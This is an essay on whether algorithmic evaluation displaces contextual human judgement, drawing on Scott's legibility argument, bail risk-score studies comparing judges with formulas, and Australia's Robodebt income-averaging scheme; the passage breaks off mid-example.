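# Whether algorithmic evaluation replaces contextual human judgement, and what that means for human oversight

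## The argument that categories displace judgement, and the case for rules

Algorithmic evaluation uses fixed rules, scores or software to decide how an institution will treat a person, such as whether a court releases a defendant before trial or how many hours of home care a disabled man receives. Institutions did this with paper forms and printed tables long before they had computers. Critics hold that the practice replaces contextual judgement, in which someone weighs the facts of the particular case, including those not recorded on any form. Defenders answer that such judgement was often arbitrary or prejudiced, and that people are at least treated alike under a rule. The dispute matters for human oversight because many laws and policies now rely on a human reviewer to supply whatever the rule or software missed.

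In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the source of much of the critics' vocabulary, the political scientist James C. Scott uses a land register to illustrate the difficulty. The register records each holding's area. An official who works only from it cannot tell twenty acres of rocky slope from twenty acres of rich bottomland, even though both entries are correct. In Ireland, people who lived on milk and potatoes used to describe a holding as a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", which let a family judge whether it could live there.

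### Scott on legibility

Scott calls what the register achieves "legibility", which means making people and places readable to a central authority by sorting them into standard categories. An authority that wants taxes, conscripts or timber has to compare places it does not know, so it needs a measure that means the same everywhere. Local measures do not provide one. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Malaysian villagers might tell a traveller that the next village was "three rice-cookings" away, which helps someone on foot more than a distance in miles would, but a ministry cannot use it. The standard measure leaves out whatever the authority has no use for. The authority then acts on the measure, and its actions make what it measured fit the measure more closely.

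He illustrates this with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood. Foresters had until then divided a forest into as many equal plots as the trees took years to grow and felled one plot a year, wrongly assuming that equal plots gave equal timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead surveyed a sample plot and had assistants walk through it side by side, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and he counted the nails left over to work out how many trees were in each class. Mathematicians used the volume of a cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree of each class contained, checked the results against real trees, and drew up tables by size and age. With the tables and a few field tests, a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest.

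The tables had no entry for leaves used as fodder and thatch, for bark and roots used as medicine, or for the grazing and gathering that went on under the trees, since none of it earned the crown money. The omission did the forest no harm at first, but foresters then replanted. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and set trees of the same age in straight rows. A crew with little training could work such a forest by following a short set of written rules, and Scott says its uniformity reduced the need for the discretion required in a mixed old forest.

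The results were excellent for the first crop of trees, which could last eighty years. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on the land. The peasants lost their grazing and medicines immediately, but the timber suffered only after foresters had planted a second crop of conifers. Output fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had grown in soil that the old forest had built up, and foresters had cleared away the deadwood and underbrush that sheltered the insects, birds and mammals on which new soil depended. They tried to repair the damage with nest boxes and with ant colonies that schoolchildren tended, but kept planting a single species.

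This example supports the critics less clearly than they sometimes suppose. A forester who consulted the peasants would have learned what they were losing. But it is hard to see who in 1800 could have reported the processes behind the soil's decline, which Scott says scientists still do not entirely understand. The old forest's variety had protected it without anyone needing to understand how.

People change their behaviour in response to how they are measured. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes the French tax on windows and doors. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting the openings. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, which Scott says damaged rural health for more than a century. In a letter printed by Cato Unbound (2010), the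 political theorist Jacob Levy took this reshaping to be what separates Scott from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek's planner fails because he cannot gather the knowledge he needs, whereas Scott's planner rearranges society until he can know it, and often succeeds for administrative purposes.

Scott uses the Greek word *metis*, usually translated as "cunning", for the knowledge the planner lacks, the practical kind that people acquire only by doing a thing many times in a particular place. When a large ship nears a major port, the captain hands control to a local pilot, who knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic but might be of little use in the next one. According to a legend that Scott retells, Native Americans advised settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac's planting date may suit southern Connecticut and be wrong for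 Vermont, whereas oak leaves reach that size earlier or later depending on the hillside and the year.

Two further points in his account of metis matter for decisions about people. The first is that a firm insuring many ships can work from the probability of accidents, while a sailor cares about this voyage. Similarly, an agency with a million claimants can work from probabilities, but each claimant cares about their own case. The second is that written procedures depend on people who know when to depart from them. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow every regulation to the letter and the work nearly stops. Workers at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, did this by abandoning the quicker procedures they had devised on the job and returning to the engineers' official ones.

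Scott accepts that some tasks need more metis than others. He contrasts Red Adair, who put out oil-well fires and met a new problem each time, with a clerk who repeats the same steps in a predictable setting. He writes that explicit rules take people further the more cut-and-dried the situation is. How many of the people who apply to a given office present a new problem, as each fire did for Adair, is an empirical question.

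### From the official's desk to the software

Michael Lipsky had argued in 1980 that public services contain a great deal of such judgement. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) summarise his theory in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*. Police officers, judges, social workers and teachers, whom Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, fit abstract rules to concrete situations, and their decisions together make up the policy in practice. They can do this because they have discretion, the freedom that law or an employer gives an official to choose between outcomes in a case. Some choices are unavoidable because resources are short. For example, no tax office has the staff to check every return in full, so someone has to decide which ones to check. Other choices exist because the law leaves them open, as when an official who finds a breach of the fire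 regulations has to decide whether it is serious enough to revoke the permit.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described in 2002 how information technology moved this freedom elsewhere. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) retells the history, beginning with computers that only printed an official's decision neatly. Later the programs supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, and then a procedure for reaching the decision. The official became a "screen-level" bureaucrat who typed in forms and checked the output. The remaining discretion lay in how to read a form and what to enter. During the 1990s agencies automated the data entry too, and with the internet applicants increasingly filled in the forms themselves. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which the important choices are made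 by people who translate legislation into software and never see an individual case.

By 2014 the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit, decided 77% of applications by computer. Civil servants decided the rest, either because a check had marked the case as possible fraud or because the case involved another country and the database lacked the information. The Dutch tax authority handled about 90% of 11 million annual returns by computer. Software that applies legislation this way is a rule-based system, which means that people write its rules and it does not learn from data. A risk score, by contrast, is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person, based on recorded data.

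The Dutch account describes a change similar to the replanting of the forest. Where the law did not suit the software, agencies had the law adapted or its concepts harmonised. The legislature also made the rules so detailed that judges hearing appeals had limited room for judgement too. An applicant might therefore be unable to get from a court the judgement that was missing from the agency's decision.

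Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a front-line official could soften a rule for one person. Once programmers have encoded the rule, an agency can soften it only by redesigning the system, which changes the rule for everyone the new design covers.

Zouridis and his co-authors limit their claim that discretion disappears from the front line to large agencies that make routine decisions in bulk. They make no such claim about courts, schools, social work or the police. They also report research that complicates their claim. Dutch inspectors found ways to protect their freedom after their employers introduced new enforcement software, and a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that front-line choice had become hidden but had not moved. Pääkkönen and colleagues reach a similar view through the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who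 studied a state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they decided when and how repairs took place, and gained power over the plant. On this theory, strict rules push discretion to wherever uncertainty remains. In a benefits office, that may be with the clerk who decides which category fits a claimant's complicated circumstances.

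In 2019, the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein added an argument about when errors can be corrected. They called systems that make decisions directly about people "street-level algorithms", and their examples include YouTube's content moderation and the scores that criminal courts use to predict reoffending. An official who meets a case that nobody imagined when writing the rule can consider the rule's purpose before deciding. An algorithm with preset criteria, or one that engineers have trained on past cases, applies its existing boundary to the new case. Engineers can correct the boundary once somebody notices the error, but by then the algorithm has already made decisions about the first people with that kind of case.

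Pääkkönen and colleagues accept that algorithms are inflexible in this way, but object that the theory covers only full automation, whereas in most real systems people and software produce the result together. This inflexibility is found in rule-based systems and in models that classify cases using earlier training data. Whether it also applies to a language model that can read an entire case file is a separate question.

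### What a category can lose

Complaints about lost context cover three different failures, and each needs its own repair.

The simplest case is that nobody recorded the fact. The land register has no column for cows, and Beckmann's assistants had no nail for fodder. An institution can add a column if someone tells it what is missing, but it cannot add one for every fact that might one day matter. A reviewer who sees only the completed form has no more information than the software. To learn the missing fact, the reviewer has to speak to the person or to somebody who knows them.

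An institution may also have a fact on file and give it no weight. Zouridis and colleagues open their chapter with the film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter has had a heart attack and his doctor will not let him return to work, but an official assessment finds him fit. Without seeing the scoring rule, he cannot tell whether the assessment left out his doctor's opinion or included it but gave it no points. In the second case, adding a box to the form would change nothing, because the problem is in the formula. A reviewer could then help only by giving the opinion the weight it lacks in the formula.

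Reasons for making an exception can also be lost. In an unusual case, applying a rule can still defeat its purpose even when every relevant fact is on record and has the weight its makers intended. More data will not fix that. Somebody must have the authority to depart from the rule and be willing to justify doing so. Dedyaev's point about softening applies most of all to this loss, since encoding a rule preserves the information about the claimant but removes the person who could have said that the rule should not apply.

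### The case for rules

Dutch officials once had wide scope for contextual judgement. Many policy areas had virtually no detailed rules, and until the end of the 1980s the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs. Offices relied instead on their own informal codes. Zouridis and colleagues report that under one such code, women students received a smaller study grant than men because officials supposed that women could sew their own clothes. The officials at least believed they were taking personal circumstances into account.

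A fixed rule offers protection against this because the official must ignore everything outside the listed criteria, including their own opinion of women or of the applicant's accent. A legislature can write the same prejudice into a rule, which then applies to every woman in the country. But opponents can identify and challenge a written rule, whereas a student who received less by custom might never have learned that the custom existed.

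The oldest argument for rules is that they treat like cases alike. In the classical picture of bureaucracy, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an organisation should handle all its cases consistently, so that the result does not depend on which official handles the file. Weber offered this as an ideal type that no real office fully achieves, but claimants still want consistent treatment. If two families have the same income and the same number of children but only one receives help, the other has a grievance, even if the first was helped because its caseworker knew it well.

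Predictability is a separate good, because people can plan around a rule they know in advance, even a harsh one. Scott himself describes a government that lacked the records this requires. The French crown in the seventeenth century had so little information about land and income that its direct tax was very uneven, and no community paid more than a third of its assessment. To cover the shortfall, the crown extracted forced loans, sold offices and lodged soldiers in towns, often ruining them. A register of property would have made taxation more thorough and let the state base its demands on what people could pay.

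Standard categories can also protect people from whoever holds local power. Feudal lords who could not openly raise a customary due could alter the measure instead, for instance by lending grain to peasants in smaller baskets. A uniform bushel prevents this. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave the example of the late Roman landowner Flavius Apion, whose hired men beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian disapproved but could do little, partly because Apion headed his bureaucracy. Being invisible to the state does not free tenants from a landlord who can see them. Scott grants much of this. He observes in Cato Unbound that a local guide can manipulate an outsider who depends on him, and he acknowledges in the book that practical knowledge is often inseparable from domination and exclusion.

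Helping people requires legibility too. Scott gives the example of a road in Connecticut that people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Four other towns also have a Durham Road. If someone is bleeding after a crash, the ambulance dispatcher needs to know which one they are on, and can identify it by the state's name, Route 77. A welfare agency that wants to reach people with a particular disability also needs a way to identify them.

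The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), found that officials adopt numbers when outsiders distrust them. Trusted officials can openly decide from experience, but those under suspicion want grounds that a hostile reader can check, and a formula provides them. This fits awkwardly with Scott's account of confident planners, since Porter's officials quantify because their position is weak. It also suggests that an appeal to restore discretion will fail wherever the formula was adopted because the public distrusted officials. Porter nonetheless agrees with Scott that society must be remade before anyone can quantify it, in a passage Scott reproduces from one of Porter's essays.

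The case for rules also rests on the empirical claim that mechanical prediction (prediction by a fixed formula) is more accurate than an expert's overall impression. Bail decisions provide a test of this claim.

None of these benefits is automatic. Treating people in a category alike is fair only if they are alike in the respect that matters, and the two twenty-acre farms were not. Applicants can predict decisions only if the institution publishes a rule they can understand. Protection from an official's prejudice is worth less if a programmer or data analyst can act on prejudice instead, since their choices affect far more people and applicants never meet them.

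### How far Scott's argument reaches

Scott was arguing against planning that shuts out local correction, a narrower target than rules in general, and he said explicitly that he was making no blanket case against bureaucratic planning. In his account, disasters such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers required four elements together: legibility, an uncritical faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state ready to impose the plan by force, and a population too weak to resist. He called simplifications on their own "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", as vital to welfare and freedom as to despotism. He thought planners' ambitions could lead to reform where they had to negotiate with organised citizens.

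Reviewers have questioned even the narrower claim. David Laitin, a political scientist at Stanford, objected in 1999 that an author who can draw on the entire historical record will always find confirming cases, and that Scott made little attempt to weigh the cases that didn't fit. Russell Hardin, a professor of politics, argued that collectivisation failed because of bad incentives and that neglect of local knowledge played no essential part. Both objections are fair. Scott's book shows in detail how simplification can do damage, but it does not sample ordinary administrative categories, so it cannot show how often they harm the people in them.

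Later writers have nevertheless applied it to software. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that programmers repeat the simplifications Scott described, but faster and in far more places. The essay concedes that rule by laws improved on rule by rulers. It also identifies a change from Scott's example of the forester, who could read his own tables. When an AI system constructs the categories, the result may be legible to another program or company but not to the person formally in charge.

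If local correction separates a tolerable simplification from a dangerous one, it matters a good deal who may correct an automated result. The usual arrangement, called a human in the loop, requires a person to review or approve the system's output before it takes effect. Replacing that output with another decision is called an override. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, so lawyers speak of meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer who is informed, independent and able to change the result. A reviewer needs only the authority to override to restore an exception, but also needs time and permission to ask questions to recover a fact that nobody recorded.

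## Bail judges and risk scores

Evidence that formulas can predict better than experts predates courtroom software. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same things, such as how students would do in training or whether parolees would reoffend. The formula did at least roughly as well as the expert in all but one study. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

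Two of Grove's findings are a problem for anyone who trusts in knowing the case. Experience did not help the experts catch up with the formula, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material. An interview is how an official would normally learn a fact that no form asks for, but it also produces impressions that feel informative and may predict nothing.

Meehl described a case for overriding the formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data. A reviewer who knows about the leg should override the equation, and this is easy to justify because the fact is certain and everyone agrees on what follows from it. A judge's sense that a defendant seems unreliable is not certain,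 and people disagree about what follows from it. If reviewers override scores because of such impressions, they will make the predictions worse.

### What the judge sees

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision rests largely on predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges in New York City have to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges elsewhere also consider whether the defendant would commit a new crime. Without a risk score, a judge bases the prediction on the charge, the criminal record and the impression the defendant gives.

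Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that introduced a risk score in the mid-2000s. Their 2023 working paper describes the version used from 2016 to early 2020. Its developers searched the records of released defendants for characteristics associated with missing court or being arrested again, including age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on parole. Each characteristic was worth a number of points, which were added into separate totals for missing court (0 to 73) and for a new arrest (0 to 30). The agency then converted each total into a score from 1 to 6.

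A table converts the two scores into a recommendation. The recommendation was release without conditions for about a quarter of defendants, and release with regular check-ins by telephone or in person for another 59%. A score of 6 for new arrest led to a recommendation of detention regardless of the other score, which happened in about 16% of cases.

The judge receives a report with both scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also includes details the formula doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number and a description of the charges. A pretrial services officer can add warnings. One redacted report concerned a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The scores were 4 for new arrest and 5 for missing court, so the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins. The officer advised harsher treatment, citing a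 threat to others, signs of mental illness and the fact that the defendant was already on release for similar charges. The judge had to decide how much weight to give all of this information.

Judges in the city could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people whom the formula would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. But they usually decided from the report, before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes. The judge typically asked no questions, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little, so the judge had almost no opportunity to learn anything that was missing from the file.

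### The missing outcomes

To find out whether a judge or a formula predicts better, researchers need to know what defendants did after release, but they can't observe this for defendants the judge detained. If a judge jails a man with a low risk score because she thinks he will flee, nobody learns whether she was right, because he can't flee from jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's own decision determines which outcomes enter the data.

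Ignoring the missing outcomes for detained people can make a formula look better than it is. If judges notice real warning signs that aren't in the database, the people they detain are more dangerous than released people with the same record. A formula built from the released group will underestimate the detained group's risk, and a researcher who uses the released group to fill in the missing outcomes will make the same mistake.

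Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, faced this problem with New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, using only information that judges had at the hearing, and then simulated detaining people in order of predicted risk. In these simulations, the city could have reduced crime by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the outcome that New York judges are supposed to predict.

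The simulation filled in missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, so on its own it was open to the objection above. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore made a second comparison. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to detain until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more misconduct than the stricter judges' choices had.

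Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict judges' decisions, to see where the judges went wrong. From this they concluded that judges responded to "noise" as if it were a signal. A model of a judge keeps the judge's general habits but drops the departures from them in particular cases. If those departures reflected real knowledge of the defendant, dropping them should make the decisions worse.

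Nobody had used this algorithm in a New York courtroom, so the figures estimate what would have been possible if the city had followed it exactly. Ashesh Rambachan later made a more cautious estimate for the same city. He found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate does not show how well the other judges predicted misconduct.

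### When judges override

The judges in Kleinberg's study worked without the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what happens when judges see a risk score and depart from it, using data on 62 judges and 37,855 cases.

The researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants should do at least as well as a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If she ranks defendants by risk as the formula does and is merely more lenient than its designers, the defendants she releases will misbehave at the same rate as those the formula releases. The rates differ only if she ranks people differently, so the method separates her skill at prediction from her leniency.

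The formula would have released some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are missing. The researchers could estimate these outcomes because the court assigned judges by shift, which made the match between judge and defendant close to random. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Many judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the extension was short.

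Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it. Misconduct among released defendants averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula, a 15% increase. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

The study's averages show how judges could do worse than chance. The city released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again less often than those released. The estimate is uncertain enough that the two groups may have been equally risky. Even then, the judges would have failed to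 pick out the riskier defendants when deciding whom to jail.

The result depends on the near-random assignment of judges and on extending those lines. If the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient actual judge and allowed for either extreme among the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse. The result also changed little under different definitions of misconduct, which counts against the suggestion that these judges were simply more worried about violence than about missed court dates.

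### What the better judges did

The other 10% of judges beat the formula. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They did not differ from their colleagues in gender, race, politics or years of experience, but they were less likely to be former police officers. Angelova and colleagues concluded that these judges did better because of how they used information that the formula lacked.

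Much of that information was on the report. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people who had a warning from the pretrial officer, although a warning did predict misconduct. The formula gave no weight to these facts, which are the kind of context the earlier argument said was lost, but most judges gave weight to the wrong ones.

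The two groups also set different conditions for the people they released. At the same risk score, weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set a money bail, which requires guessing what the defendant can pay, because the report contained nothing about the defendant's finances. The better judges were more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and money.

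The researchers then examined how release rates changed after a defendant out on release was arrested for a serious violent crime such as murder or rape. The judges now hearing cases had usually not released that person, and the arrest provided almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while better judges' rates barely changed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants.

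This is strong evidence against letting whichever judge is on the bench decide when to override the score. It is weaker evidence against contextual judgement, because a judge who reads a two-page summary and asks no questions is not fully weighing the particular case. The critics could say that the city had already removed the context, so the study measured judgement without it. Grove's finding about interviews is a reason to doubt that longer hearings would have improved the weaker judges' decisions, but the study did not test this. It also does not show how well reviewers do when they can make enquiries, as child-protection workers can.

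### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results much more favourable to the judge. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on nine facts about criminal history together with the defendant's age. It rates the risk of missing court and of new crime on six-level scales and adds a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. The researchers gave the judge the PSA only in a randomly chosen half of cases.

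*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated as risky. It had no substantial effect on racial differences.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) then examined whether the decisions became more accurate, using an updated set of 1,891 cases. They counted two kinds of decision as errors, a signature bond for someone who then misbehaved and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. The second error can't be observed in any single case, but random assignment lets researchers compare how often it occurred in the two groups.

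Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 700 people who then stay out of trouble, and with it she gives them to 720 such people. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge must therefore have imposed unnecessary bail on about 20 more people in the group without the PSA. Calculating this difference doesn't require identifying those people or knowing how many in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, because that total is about the same in both groups and cancels out.

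The actual difference was close to zero. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 76% after seeing it, and the error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also checked whether seeing the PSA made the judge better at spotting recommendations that should be overridden, and found no clear sign that it did.

They also estimated how the formula would have done alone. The formula alone decided bail for no defendant in the trial, so they could give only a range. The formula would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially for non-white defendants. Its overall error rate for new violent crime was also higher. Whether this matters depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the data favour the judge once an unnecessary bail order counts as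 at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, they favour the judge even if unnecessary bail counts as only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The researchers gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its answers would also have led to more unnecessary bail. The test used a general model and only the PSA's short list of inputs, so it provides little evidence of what a model could do with the whole file. The trial results are provisional, covering about 40% of the cases the researchers enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

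The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies measured different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the formula recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. A rule that recommends bail so much more often will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants well. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County score may therefore have ranked people better than the judge did, while the county's formula set too low a threshold for recommending bail. The mid-Atlantic city had also tested its score on its own defendants, and its judges held almost no hearing, either of which could have helped the formula perform better there.

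Statistics can show who is more likely to miss court, but somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, which means choosing how many harmless people to burden in order to stop one who is not harmless. When the judge in Dane County disagreed with the recommendation, it was mostly to be more lenient. An oversight review that treated every such override as a failure to follow the evidence would have missed that the judge may have been making a different choice about how much risk to accept.

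### Recommendations in Kentucky

Since 2011, Kentucky law has required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in the number of people released, which faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Kleinberg's simulations had suggested large gains, but they assumed that courts would follow the algorithm, and Kentucky's judges were free to depart from it.

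In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separated the effect of the score from the effect of the advice attached to it. Kentucky judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The recommendation added no facts about the defendant, so she suggests that it changed the consequences the judge might face for the decision.

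The selective labels problem helps to explain why judges face more blame for mistaken releases than for mistaken detentions. People can see when someone a judge released commits a violent crime, but they can't see whether someone she jailed would have been harmless. A lenient recommendation helps her defend a release that goes wrong. Scores can therefore make judges more willing to release people without making the judges better informed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people they were jailing unnecessarily.

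The same pressure can work in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. An observer who counted only how often judges agreed with the formula might have mistaken the increase for better use of the evidence.

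Kentucky judges also varied in how far they followed the lenient advice. Albright found that, as a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, with white defendants more likely to receive it. The inequality came from judges' discretion about when to follow the formula, which treated these defendants alike, so a test of the formula alone would not reveal it.

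The review *Man and Machine* (2026) finds that such tools have so far had at most a modest effect on judges' bail and sentencing decisions generally. That fits the findings from Dane County and Stevenson's findings. Albright's larger figure applies to marginal cases, where a judge might have gone either way. On this evidence, risk scores have not replaced judges' discretion over bail, though most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used that discretion badly.

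### Individual justice

All of these studies treat a good decision as an accurate one. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a different reason for keeping a person involved, which he calls individual justice. This is the idea that people are owed a decision that assesses their own case on its merits, without generalising from how others behaved. Suppose two defendants have each missed court twice, one because he was hiding from the police and the other because he was in hospital. A formula that counts missed dates gives them the same points. The second man has a complaint even if the formula is right about most people with two missed dates, because nobody considered his reason.

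Judges generalise too. A judge who expects a man with a steady job to come back to court is relying on her beliefs about other men with steady jobs. Even in Meehl's broken-leg example, we know that the professor will stay at home only because people with broken legs usually do. Every prediction about a person draws on what has happened to others, so the choice is between generalisations that someone has written down and tested and a judge's own unwritten ones.

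The mid-Atlantic findings give this reply considerable support. Judges there counted missing telephone numbers against defendants, although this predicted little. After an unrelated person committed a violent crime, they also jailed more of the non-white defendants who came next. In those cases, human judges failed to assess defendants on their own merits. A fixed formula could not have reacted to the unrelated crime.

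So the case for individual justice can rest on procedure, but not on the idea that judges assess people as individuals while using a formula means judging them as members of a group. The man who was in hospital can tell a judge so, and the judge can check his story and change her mind. He can't do this with a formula that has no input for his reason. But this benefit comes from the exchange between him and the judge, and putting a judge in charge doesn't guarantee one. If the judge has already decided and asks him nothing during a five-minute video hearing, he has no more chance of being heard than he would with the formula.

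A bail decision also involves choosing a response to the defendant, as well as predicting risk. The mid-Atlantic formula could recommend release, check-ins or detention, but it never recommended treatment for an addiction. The better judges ordered such treatment more often, which suggests that they were considering what each defendant needed to come back to court. The study does not show that the treatment orders caused the judges' better results, but they are the closest thing in the bail research to contextual judgement that worked.

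Anyone who puts individual justice ahead of accuracy has to accept that other people may be harmed as a result. If judges predict worse than a formula at the same release rate, there will be more victims of crime or more missed court dates. To avoid that, the court would have to jail more defendants, including some who would have done nothing wrong if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the difference in the mid-Atlantic city is about 300 extra incidents of misconduct a year. The interim results from Dane County show no such harm, since the judge there made fewer unnecessary bail orders than the formula would have.

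## Welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion in welfare debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Whether someone owed a debt depended on what they had earned in a particular fortnight, which a payslip could show. Unlike errors in bail decisions, the scheme's errors therefore can't be blamed on the difficulty of predicting behaviour.

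### Dividing a year's income by 26

How much an Australian receives in working-age benefits depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, while employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. Centrelink's computers compared the two records and listed people who seemed to have earned more over the year than they had declared.

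Before 2015, compliance officers treated an entry on this list as a reason to investigate. They took on about 20,000 cases a year, asked the recipient for payslips or bank statements, and could legally require an employer to supply records if the recipient had none. They then calculated any debt from the recipient's actual pay in each fortnight, though they sometimes used an average when they could find no better evidence.

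Robodebt routinely used average income in place of payslips. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and correctly declares no earnings while on benefit for the other 13. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The system would divide this by 26 and assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing.

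The size of the debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as earnings rise. The real test had several steps, but in a simplified version, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would then reduce the payment by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the calculation would produce a debt of A$5,525 for someone who had correctly received A$6,500.

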